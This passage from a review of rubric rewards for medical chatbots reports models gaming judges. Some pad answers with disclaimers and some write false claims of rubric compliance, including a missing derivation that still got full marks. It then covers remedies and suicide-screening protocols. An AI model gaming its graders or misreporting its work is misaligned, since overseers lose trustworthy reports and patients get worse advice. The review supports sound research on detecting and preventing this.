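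When each question has its own rubric, evidence that the criteria work does not accumulate from one question to the next. Researchers could test the PHQ-9 on thousands of patients because all of them answered the same nine questions, but they can't test a HealthBench criterion written for one conversation this way. A score of 0.6 also means different things in different conversations, because some lists of criteria are harder to satisfy than others. Averaging over 5,000 conversations evens this out when comparing two models, but in training each list has to rank a few replies to its own question.

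Researchers could still test reliability at that level by having two physicians write separate rubrics for the same conversation and a judge score the same replies with both. If the rubrics ranked the replies differently, the reward would depend on who wrote the rubric. The closest test so far compared physicians' rubrics with machine-written ones, but it showed only that the two kinds produced models with similar average scores. To establish validity, researchers would have to show that patients do better with the higher-scoring reply.

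A developer can also combine the two approaches. The psychiatric intake project gave its judge 28 fixed items and a separate checklist for each case. Researchers can study the fixed items across cases, while the checklist covers what is particular to one patient.

Rubrics are harder to write for longer conversations. HealthBench fixes the conversation up to the last message, so the physician knows exactly what the model has to answer. In therapy, the model's questions influence what the patient says next, so criteria written in advance for the fifth reply may no longer fit. A language model could write new criteria at every turn, but no physician would have checked them before they were used in training.

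## How models game rubric scores, and what reduces it

A rubric score can rise in two ways even when the answers are no better. The judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures separately and found both. The paper came from Scale AI, as did *Rubrics as Rewards*.

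### Credit for things the answer does not contain

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, all with machine-written rubrics. They trained the model twice on each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run.

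Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the judges' mistakes by having a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. The weak judge wrongly gave credit more often (10.3% of criteria) than it wrongly withheld it (6.8%).

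Agreement on an untrained model's answers reveals little about training, because training changes the answers in whatever direction earns credit. The team therefore tracked the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here N is 1 if the training judge credits criterion k now but did not 25 updates earlier, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, in the model's reply to a worried parent. If all three panel models reject the one worth 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If only two reject it, the rate is zero, because a split panel counts in the judge's favor. The published rates cover 300 test questions per subject.

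| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of medical training, nearly two thirds of the new credit from the weak judge was undeserved, even though the same judge had been right about 83% of criteria on the untrained model's answers. This share had risen during training, and the rise is more informative than the level. A weak judge's mistakes are concentrated among criteria that have just switched from "unmet" to "met", so even the first measurement would be well above the judge's average error rate. Some of the rise may have occurred because the model was running out of real improvements, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credit. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

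HealthBench provides an outside check because it uses physician-written criteria and a different judge. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7% while its training reward kept rising. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its published scores give 19%. The model trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

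The team sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types, using GPT-5.4 to describe each mistake and a smaller model to classify it. The clinical examples in this table are invented.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and checking kidney function | Advises stopping ibuprofen |
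| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that suicidal thoughts with a plan need emergency help | Suggests reaching out if things get worse |
| Matches the topic but not the specific claim | 29.4% | Recommends measuring the lithium level in the blood | Recommends regular blood tests |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Both judges had instructions to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing, so the instruction alone is evidently not enough to prevent these mistakes.

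The panel can be wrong too. On about 3,200 medical criteria marked by human experts, the panel members' agreement with the experts ranged from 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100 (macro F1), and the strong training judge scored 80.2. The panel members therefore matched the experts about as well as the judge they were checking, so some of that judge's 15–21% exploitation rate may come from the panel's own errors. The weak judge scored clearly lower, at 76.3, though the gap was smaller than the exploitation rates might suggest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes an experiment in which models trained against judges that reason before marking also fooled a stronger reference judge.

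### High-scoring answers that judges like less

A stricter judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Using 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

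| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The size of this reversal depends partly on the instructions the team gave the models for judging without a rubric. The models had to rate conciseness separately, pay special attention to factual errors, and score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, whose answers were about a third as long. Clinicians or patients might put more weight on completeness, and the team did not ask any to compare the answers.

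On HealthBench questions, the decline was much smaller. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the prompts where both ways of judging produced a winner. The likelier reason is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the other medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues think the smaller decline fits the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to faults, but those rubrics can't explain the ratings because the model never trained on them and these judges didn't see them.

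The trained model's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but the panel judged its answers to the same questions slightly worse than before. Even the mild version of this result means that HealthBench gains, such as those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, are weak evidence that people would find the answers better.

### Why the answers grow

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to the content of the criteria. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. A rubric writer can list what a reply about a feverish baby should contain, but not everything that might be wrong with it. For example, a physician may think to penalise a recommendation of ibuprofen but overlook aspirin, a cold bath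 or false reassurance.

Training then raised the scores that were easiest to raise. The model satisfied 27.6% of the inclusion criteria by weight before training and 42.5% afterwards, while its score on the fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are easy to add because advice to consult a doctor takes one sentence and fits almost any medical question.

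The longer answers also contained more false statements. The number of false claims rose with the number of inclusion criteria the model satisfied on a question (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false stayed about the same (−0.01). Training seems to have made the model say more without making each statement less reliable, though the extra false claims can still harm patients who act on them.

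This evidence is correlational. The team leaves a direct test, retraining the model with more weight on faults, for later work. It also ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between runs could be chance. A language model wrote the training rubrics, so rubrics written by physicians might do less damage. HealthBench's criteria give 22.5% of their weight to faults, which is more balanced but still lopsided.

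*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to rewards that add up scores for separate criteria. A model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with unrequested advice, much as points for skill could offset a safety failure in TherapyGym. In one of the paper's examples, the response doesn't mention calling 911 until after 2,165 characters.

In that study, a model trained on clinical consultations covered more of its rubric than the untrained model but gave less appropriate answers, judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. The researchers then kept the wording of the rubric's criteria but grouped them, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the loss in appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length is probably more a symptom than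 a cause. Missing criteria could explain much of the remaining two thirds.

### Making judge errors less profitable

The most obvious way to reduce undeserved credit is to use a better judge, which helped in Scale AI's experiments. Medical training lowered overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, by 2.26 points out of 7 under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong judge. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The other remedies are cheaper or work with whatever judge the developer can afford.

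**Stopping at the right time.** Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the model's own instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\right]$$

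Here o is an answer, x is the question, C is the rubric, and π is the probability the model assigns to the answer, with its logarithm averaged over word fragments. If the average log-probability is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −0.5. The gap closes towards zero as the model learns to give such answers without seeing the rubric. If the gap stops closing while the reward keeps rising, the model is probably learning to game the judge's scoring.

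The gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 updates of them in every run. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide when to stop. But the practical benefit was small. In medical training with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The method also can't reveal a missing criterion, because the model writes its comparison answers to the same incomplete rubric.

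**Leaving out criteria at random.** Some machine-written criteria are easy to game. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a rubric about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two medical names for the condition. A model that learns to insert such wording is rewarded for it at every update.

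Rubric Dropout makes that income unreliable. For each question at each update, a program leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria. It leaves out the same ones for every answer in the group, because GRPO could not otherwise compare their rewards. If an answer's full lead over its group is u, a fraction f of the criteria is missing, and δ is the answer's lead on criterion k, then before GRPO rescales the rewards:

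$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers both lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria missing, both leads average 2, but the first is either 0 or 4 each time, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. An answer that is better in several ways therefore has a steadier lead than one that relies on a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this only as intuition for why the method might work.

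They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. When no criteria were dropped, the eight-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after 240 updates and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Between updates 400 and 600, its score from Claude averaged 28.2%, compared with 30.1% when half the criteria were dropped. The gain was larger in science, from 50.4% to 57.4%. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

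The medical gain is less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these settings, a four-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria missing. With dropout, the model averaged 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Chance differences between runs can therefore exceed the larger model's two-point gain. Dropout still scored higher in 11 of the 12 main comparisons, so it probably has some effect. But it barely changed the best score in the larger medical model's run (31.5%, against 31.2% without it), so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained almost nothing from it.

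Another version drops criteria that repeat one another as a block. If three criteria restate one requirement, dropping each independently with a probability of one half removes all three only an eighth of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout added between 0.8 and 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from one pair of runs in the medical setting, which had only two runs of each kind. In the other pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

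The random choice is itself a problem for clinical use, because dropout turns a single, heavily weighted criterion, such as sending a feverish baby to hospital, into a noisy signal. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but have not tested this.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and New York University, describes a model that learned to certify its own work. The model first imitated answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. It then trained on rubric rewards in science. After 600 updates, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases claiming that they were correct or complied with the rubric. In one answer to a physics question, the model claimed that it had presented the derivation, written at least 7,000 words and met the criteria. The judge gave the answer full marks even though the derivation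 was missing.

Wang and colleagues had the same judge mark the suspicious answers again, but told it to ignore empty claims and quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A program then removed credit where the quoted words did not appear in the answer, or were only a heading or a request for the missing content, which lowered the average to 0.404. The new instructions therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning about empty claims from the effect of requiring quotations.

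The stricter judge graded only finished answers and never supplied the training reward. A model trained against it might learn to write short, quotable sentences that state what a criterion requires without any supporting reasoning. Requiring a quotation exposes content that the judge had only inferred, but it can't establish that a statement is true or that the rubric has the right criteria.

The model's training before the rubric rewards also mattered. Models seem to fool judges most easily when they have already seen how to flatter them. Another model first learned to match the larger model's word probabilities while writing its own answers. After the rubric rewards, only 1.7% of its answers looked suspicious, and the second marking lowered its score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

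### Filling the gaps in a rubric

**Attacking the rubric before training.** RubricArmor, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a separate team, looks for missing or vague criteria before the policy can exploit them:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and names the fault.
2. The judge checks that the answer really gets full marks. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
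3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby rewards advising an urgent examination and asking about feeding, and penalises recommending ibuprofen. An attacker could write a reply that satisfies all three criteria but also recommends aspirin for the journey. The repair might broaden the ibuprofen criterion to cover any medicine that a doctor hasn't approved. This cycle of attack and repair runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

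Across nine collections of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the same model's first drafts and 74.0% for the best existing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing an answer that had them, accuracy was 71.7%. A concrete bad answer evidently helps the repair model much more than a description of possible faults.

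Yang and colleagues then used rubrics for 2,000 everyday chatbot requests to train three small models. On HealthBench-Hard, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training on first-draft rubrics, and 32.2 after training on repaired ones. The other two models also did best with repaired rubrics. This is encouraging because nobody had written the rubrics for medicine. The evidence about gaming is only indirect, because the team did not track how often the models being trained exploited the judge. One model also played every role except the judge, so any faults it cannot recognise will be missed, and in a clinical rubric those might include the dangerous ones.

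**Rewarding precision.** The largest reported effect comes from *Eat Your Precision* (2026), whose method, FORK, aims for precision as well as coverage of the rubric. Precision usually means the share of an answer's content that belongs there, so padding lowers it. On medical questions, a model trained only on coverage won 10.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric, and FORK raised this to 68.0%. In science, the figure rose from 42.5% to 61.5%. The medical result may partly reflect a judge that marks down padding, which FORK discourages. Still, FORK kept coverage at about the level of the ordinary reward, which suggests that most of the padding had earned no rubric credit.

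**Updating the criteria during training.** A rubric written before training can miss faults that appear only during it. Some researchers compare the policy's latest answers with reference answers and add criteria for the differences. Others train a second model to write rubrics alongside the policy. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's answers and gives more weight to groups of criteria where the policy makes mistakes. It also looks for evidence in the answer before giving credit, which addresses judge errors.

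These updates can catch behaviour that no author foresaw, though only after the model has started producing it. They also make scores from different stages of training hard to compare, because a lower score may mean a worse model or a stricter rubric. A developer would need to keep a separate, fixed set of criteria to tell which had changed.

### What this suggests for fixed clinical scales

None of these experiments trained a model on a fixed clinical scale such as the CTRS, so any conclusion about such a scale is an inference from their results. A fixed scale looks easier to game in some ways. The same items apply to every conversation, so a trick that earns a high score once will earn it every time. The CTRS descriptions for higher scores also combine several requirements, so a judge that accepts part of a requirement could give a 6 for the agenda to a therapist who announces a well-organized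 agenda but doesn't follow it.

The CTRS also has some protection that the machine-written rubrics lacked. Its Pacing item measures efficient use of time, and its Understanding item measures attention to what the patient said, so a padded or irrelevant reply should lose marks. In TherapyGym, padding the messages did not raise the judge's score. But the CTRS has no item for suicide risk or abuse, and a gap like this would be expected to produce the extra crisis failures that TherapyGym reported after training on skill alone.

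Fixed items also make gaming easier to measure. Clinicians could mark the same 11 items on a few dozen conversations periodically during training, and the developer could calculate an exploitation rate from their marks instead of those of a panel of models. The rate would be rough, because the two practitioners in TherapyGym often disagreed. A steady rise would still be a warning if the clinicians applied the same standard throughout.

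Developers may not need to train as heavily on a fixed scale if they include it in the model's instructions. In Scale AI's study, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubric, about twice the best score that the model trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric. That finding has little practical use when each rubric is written for one question, because a new question arrives without one. But a fixed scale is available for every conversation, so developers can always add its items to the instructions. In TherapyGym, better instructions alone produced most of the gain, with no updates to the model that could exploit the judge's mistakes. The model might still tailor its responses to please the judge if its instructions include the judge's criteria.

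Some remedies would suit a clinical scale better than others. Stopping early, requiring quotations and dropout all leave the wording of the items unchanged. Quotations should work well for homework, which the therapist must state, but poorly for warmth or for a question that the therapist never asked. Dropping half the items from a scale of only nine or 11 would often remove most of what makes a session CBT. Attack and repair would rewrite the items, and the new wording would not have been tested on people. A developer could instead use the attacks to find dangerous sessions that score well, then forbid the dangerous behaviours in separate rules without changing the scale.

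## Interview protocols and written rules as constraints

A rule that forbids or requires a behaviour can be enforced outside the score, by a program that runs alongside the language model and blocks any output that breaks the rule, however well the rest of the conversation scores. Clinicians have long used interview protocols in a similar way. These protocols fix the questions, their order and which answers lead to further questions. A short suicide screener from Columbia University is an example of a protocol that can be turned into a program.

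### The Columbia screener, step by step

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale comes in several lengths. The short adult form, the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), has six questions, the first five about the past month:

1. Has the person wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up?
2. Have they had thoughts of killing themselves?
3. Have they thought about how they might do it?
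4. Have they had some intention of acting on the thoughts?
5. Have they worked out a plan, and did they intend to carry it out?
6. Have they ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life? If so, was it within the past three months?

Everyone answers questions 1 and 2. A yes to question 2 leads to questions 3 to 6, while a no leads straight to question 6:

```
ask(1); ask(2)
if answer[2] == "yes":
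    ask(3); ask(4); ask(5)
ask(6)
if answer[6] == "yes":
    ask("within the past three months?")
```

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is tired of everything, and the program starts the screener. She answers yes to the first two questions. The language model records each reply as a yes or a no, and the program then asks question 3, so the model cannot switch to giving advice about sleep. She has thought about a method but has no intention of acting and no plan. At question 6 she mentions an attempt ten years ago.

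The screener has no total score. On a help page by Blueprint, a health software company, a yes to question 1 or 2 means low risk, a yes to question 3 or 6 means medium risk, and a yes to question 4 or 5, or to the follow-up about the past three months, means high risk. The woman has four yes answers and is at medium risk, so she should see a professional for further evaluation. A man who denies any suicidal thoughts but made preparations last month has only two yes answers, yet he is at high risk and needs immediate evaluation. Adding up the yes answers would wrongly rank her risk above his. The interviewer learns of the man's preparations only because everyone is asked question 6. The children's form, the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *C SSRS Screener Child 2026* (2026), prints "Always ask question 6" above that question.

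The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* advises organisations to set their own thresholds for referral, counselling and hospital care after screening. The review *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* reports that most studies counted any recent suicidal thoughts or an attempt as a positive result, but one did not count a wish to be dead.

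Turning the form into code can lose information. *cssrs_screener*, a function for the statistics language R, takes six yes-or-no inputs and returns a risk category, but its only input about behaviour covers the past three months. The function would still put the woman at medium risk because of her answer to question 3. Someone whose only yes answer was about an attempt ten years ago would have nowhere to enter it.

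A chatbot's weakest step is probably interpreting the reply. If the woman answers question 2 with "not really, not like that" and the model records a no, the program skips questions 3 to 5, two of which can reveal high risk. A safer program would repeat the question after an unclear answer. It should also print each question as written, because a model told to be gentle may make the wording less direct, and the Columbia Lighthouse Project considers plain, direct language the best way to get honest answers.

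A protocol can be followed exactly and still give an inaccurate result. The pediatric review calls the evidence on the scale's measurement properties mixed. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) describe the evidence for screening instruments in psychiatric emergency departments as sparse. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, Salvi (2019) warns that the scale should not replace a complete clinical evaluation.

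### Early attempts to control the next question

A user's first message to a chatbot is often long and already answers some of the questions the chatbot would ask. In *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage*, Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to ask only the remaining questions. They first trained T5, a language model, to write follow-up questions to posts on a Reddit depression forum, using forum comments that resembled PHQ-9 questions. Before this training, T5 produced questions such as "What was the estimated dose of suicide?" The training helped a good deal, but the model still asked about things the user had already explained.

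The team therefore built PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 posts, each labelled to show which PHQ-9 items it already answers. Five crowd workers labelled the posts, and mental health professionals reviewed the labels. Only 741 posts addressed thoughts of death or self-harm, so a model would have to raise the subject with most posters. The team then trained a classifier to predict the labels. At the classifier's strictest setting, the correlation between its predictions and the labels was 0.70 for thoughts of death, 0.17 for feeling like a failure and zero for poor concentration.

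Some of the labels are doubtful. In one printed example, the remark that the user's family "did not ever suspect anything" counts as an answer to the item about feeling like a failure. The label "answered" also gives less information than an answer on the PHQ-9, which records how often a symptom occurred over two weeks. Skipping questions is a reasonable way to spare users repetition when a mistake would do little harm. But if the suicide item is wrongly labeled "answered", nobody asks the user about it, so even the classifier's best result doesn't justify skipping that item. Gupta and colleagues left generating questions from these labels to later work.

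*ProKnow* (Roy, Rawte and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping group of researchers, addresses the order of questions. Psychiatrists expanded each item of the PHQ-9 and of a similar anxiety questionnaire into a ranked series of questions. For nervousness, the questions cover whether the patient feels nervous, how often, what may be causing it, what they have tried and what other symptoms they have. The program scores each candidate question on its probability under the language model, its place in the series, its similarity to a medical knowledge base and its match with a list of approved clinical terms. It then picks the question with the highest total score.

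*ProKnow* describes this as constrained generation, but a sum cannot guarantee the order of the questions, because a question can be chosen out of turn if the language model assigns it a high enough probability.

Roy and colleagues report that the method made questions 89% safer and cut ordering errors by 96%. "Safer" means that a question contained fewer terms missing from the approved list, which the program also uses to choose questions. This measure would pass a cruel question made of listed words such as "hopelessness" and might fail a sensible one about a bereavement. The 96% cut started from an ordering error that was already at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also found mistakes in 18% of cases, for instance when the program mixed up "Do you feel nervous?" with the follow-up about how often.

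### A structured interview for post-traumatic stress

*TRUST* (Tu, Powers and colleagues, 2025) applies a much longer protocol, the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale, which is the standard diagnostic interview for post-traumatic stress disorder. The system conducts the interview using a database of its 92 variables, such as how strongly the patient avoids memories of the trauma, and 241 prepared questions. Some variables apply to everyone, while others depend on earlier answers. The database also marks core questions, which the interviewer must ask, and optional follow-ups.

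For each variable, the system repeats a short cycle:

1. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) chooses the kind of remark to make next, such as an acknowledgement, a request for clarification or a protocol question.
2. If it chooses a protocol question, it must pick one from those still available for this variable. Otherwise it writes its own reply.
3. After the patient answers, the model decides whether it has enough information to score the variable. If not, the cycle starts again.

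The third step spares patients from repeating themselves, but it also weakens the constraint. One full answer can settle several questions, so the model can judge that it has enough information and end the cycle before every core question has come up. A stricter design would let the model skip only optional questions.

To test the system, the team had a language model play real patients, using transcripts of their original interviews. A psychologist who specialises in the disorder and a conversation expert with a background in linguistics compared five of the new interviews with the originals, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). Their average scores were −0.14 and 0.03, which Tu and colleagues count as equivalent to the clinicians. Two language models rated the same interviews at 1.68 and 1.76, which would have put the system far above the clinicians.

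Five interviews are a small sample, and the simulated patients sometimes invented details when the transcript had no answer. The comparison assesses how well the system conducted the interviews, not whether it reached the right diagnosis. The mistakes the experts found are still informative because they occurred mainly in the parts the protocol leaves open. In four of the five interviews, the psychologist noticed exaggerated interpretations of what the patient had said. On an item about gaps in the patient's memory, the model asked the patient to recount details of the trauma that the diagnosis did not require.

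### Choosing the most informative question

Both the screener and *TRUST* fix the possible paths in advance. Adaptive testing instead calculates after each answer which question would reveal most about this person. The mathematics, called item response theory, places people and questions on the same scale. If θ is the severity of a person's condition, the chance of a yes to a question is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

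Here b is the severity at which half of people would say yes, and a shows how sharply the question separates people on either side of that point. The information that the question gives about θ is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P(\theta)\bigr)$$

A question is most informative when yes and no are equally likely. For someone whose estimated severity θ is 0, a question about low mood with a = 2 and b = 0 has a 50% chance of a yes and gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information. A question about a suicide plan with a = 2 and b = 2 has a 1.8% chance of a yes and gives 0.07 units. The program would ask about mood, update its estimate of θ and repeat the calculation.

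*MAQUA* (Varadarajan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ten conditions and to answers in the person's own words. In the study, 515 people with diagnosed mental disorders answered 48 open questions and completed ten standard questionnaires. One model estimates the questionnaire scores from the wording of the answers, and the program sorts those estimates into four levels so that the theory can be applied to them. The program tracks two underlying traits, roughly emotional distress and problems with substances or eating, and picks the question that gives the most information about both together.

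Average accuracy over all ten conditions levelled off after about 12 questions, compared with 24 when the questions were asked in random order. The table shows some of the correlations between the estimates and the real questionnaires after all 48 questions.

| Condition | Questions until stable, random order | Questions until stable, MAQuA | Correlation, MAQuA | Correlation, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
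| Depression | 42 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Anxiety | 34 | 13 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 35 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Autism | 43 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Alcohol use | 40 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

For depression, asking fewer questions does not reduce accuracy. For alcohol use, however, the estimate settled at a poor level after five questions, and GPT-4, which chose its own question order, did much better in the end. Ending an interview once the estimate stabilizes is therefore risky, because the estimate may still be wrong. The test also used only stored answers, and people in a live conversation might answer differently when each question depends on the last.

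Varadarajan and colleagues used a fixed set of questions so that a language model could not invent harmful ones. That constraint works well, but the formula for choosing the next question creates a different risk. It ranks questions only by how much their answers would narrow the estimate, regardless of how much depends on those answers. Questions about rare emergencies give little information about the average person, so an efficient program would tend to ask them last or not at all. A clinical system would therefore need to ask everyone a short list of questions and select the rest adaptively.

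### Conduct rules at AI companies

Companies that run general chatbots cannot script every conversation, so they write rules about how the model should reply. An early method was OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. For requests about self-harm, the rules called for a reply that acknowledges the user's emotional state but declines to give the information. The team broke such rules into simple statements about a reply, for example that it contains an apology or uses judgemental language. A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and training used the sum

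$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here R_helpful comes from an ordinary learned reward model, φᵢ is the estimate for statement i, and wᵢ is its weight. The team chose the weights so that, on a set of generated examples, replies that obeyed the rules had higher total rewards than replies that broke them. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe replies and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. Because the rule terms are added to R_helpful, the rules take priority only to the extent that the examples resemble what the model later produces.

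In October 2025, OpenAI described a larger effort in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. More than 170 mental health clinicians helped it define good and bad replies to people in distress, write model answers and rate the results. OpenAI then used an automated grader to check how often an updated GPT-5's replies to difficult test conversations met the guidance, and clinicians compared the model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

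| Subject | Replies that met the guidance, previous GPT-5 → updated | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The two columns compare the new model with different predecessors, so the gap between them may not come from errors by the grader. The clinicians' ratings are the better evidence, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI wrote the guidance, chose the conversations and recruited the clinicians, so nobody outside the company measured the change. The figures count replies that fit the guidance and do not show what happened to the users. In hard cases, 91% of replies followed the guidance and 9% broke it, so a company might want a separate check that does not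 depend on what the model has learned.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets a short list of hard constraints, mostly about catastrophes such as biological weapons, that limit what the model may do regardless of any other consideration. Conduct towards someone in distress is mostly left to the model's judgement, with a few fixed protections, such as giving basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic argues that training a model always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, could teach it to care more about covering itself than about the user. This is a plausible worry about training, but a weaker objection to a program outside the model, which changes what the user sees without teaching the model anything.

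### Penalties and vetoes

A penalty and a veto treat the same violation differently. If S(o) is the score of an output o, and f(o) is 1 when the output breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the two approaches look for

$$\text{penalty: } \max_o\,\bigl[S(o) - \lambda f(o)\bigr] \qquad \text{veto: } \max_o\,S(o)\ \text{ subject to } f(o) = 0$$

With a penalty, an output that breaks the rule can still rank first if its score is more than λ above the alternatives. In TherapyGym, for example, a skilful session could do so despite ignoring a crisis. If λ is larger than the range of S, the penalty becomes a veto, because an output that breaks the rule can never outrank one that follows it.

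Vetoes work well when the system is replying to a user. The program can sample four replies, discard those that break a rule and send the best of the rest. It also needs a fallback for when all four fail, such as a message clinicians wrote in advance. Vetoes work less well in training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every conversation breaks the rule, and false alarms can do more damage than they would with a small penalty.

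Penalties therefore make sense where breaches vary in seriousness or are hard to detect, for example when a reply is too long or too blunt. A veto is appropriate where no amount of skill makes up for the breach, as with encouraging suicide. But if the filter misses a harmful sentence, the sentence goes through, however much priority the written rules give to preventing that harm.

### Catching a question that was never asked

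An output filter usually examines one reply at a time, so it can stop a dangerous recommendation but can't notice that the model never asked about suicide. The omission becomes definite only when the interview ends, so that is where the check belongs:

```
missing = required questions with no recorded answer
if model wants to end and missing is not empty:
    ask the first missing question
else if model wants to end:
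    allow it and send the record to a clinician
```

Schmidgall and colleagues recommend a checklist of this kind for their psychiatric intake model, which often left out critical questions.

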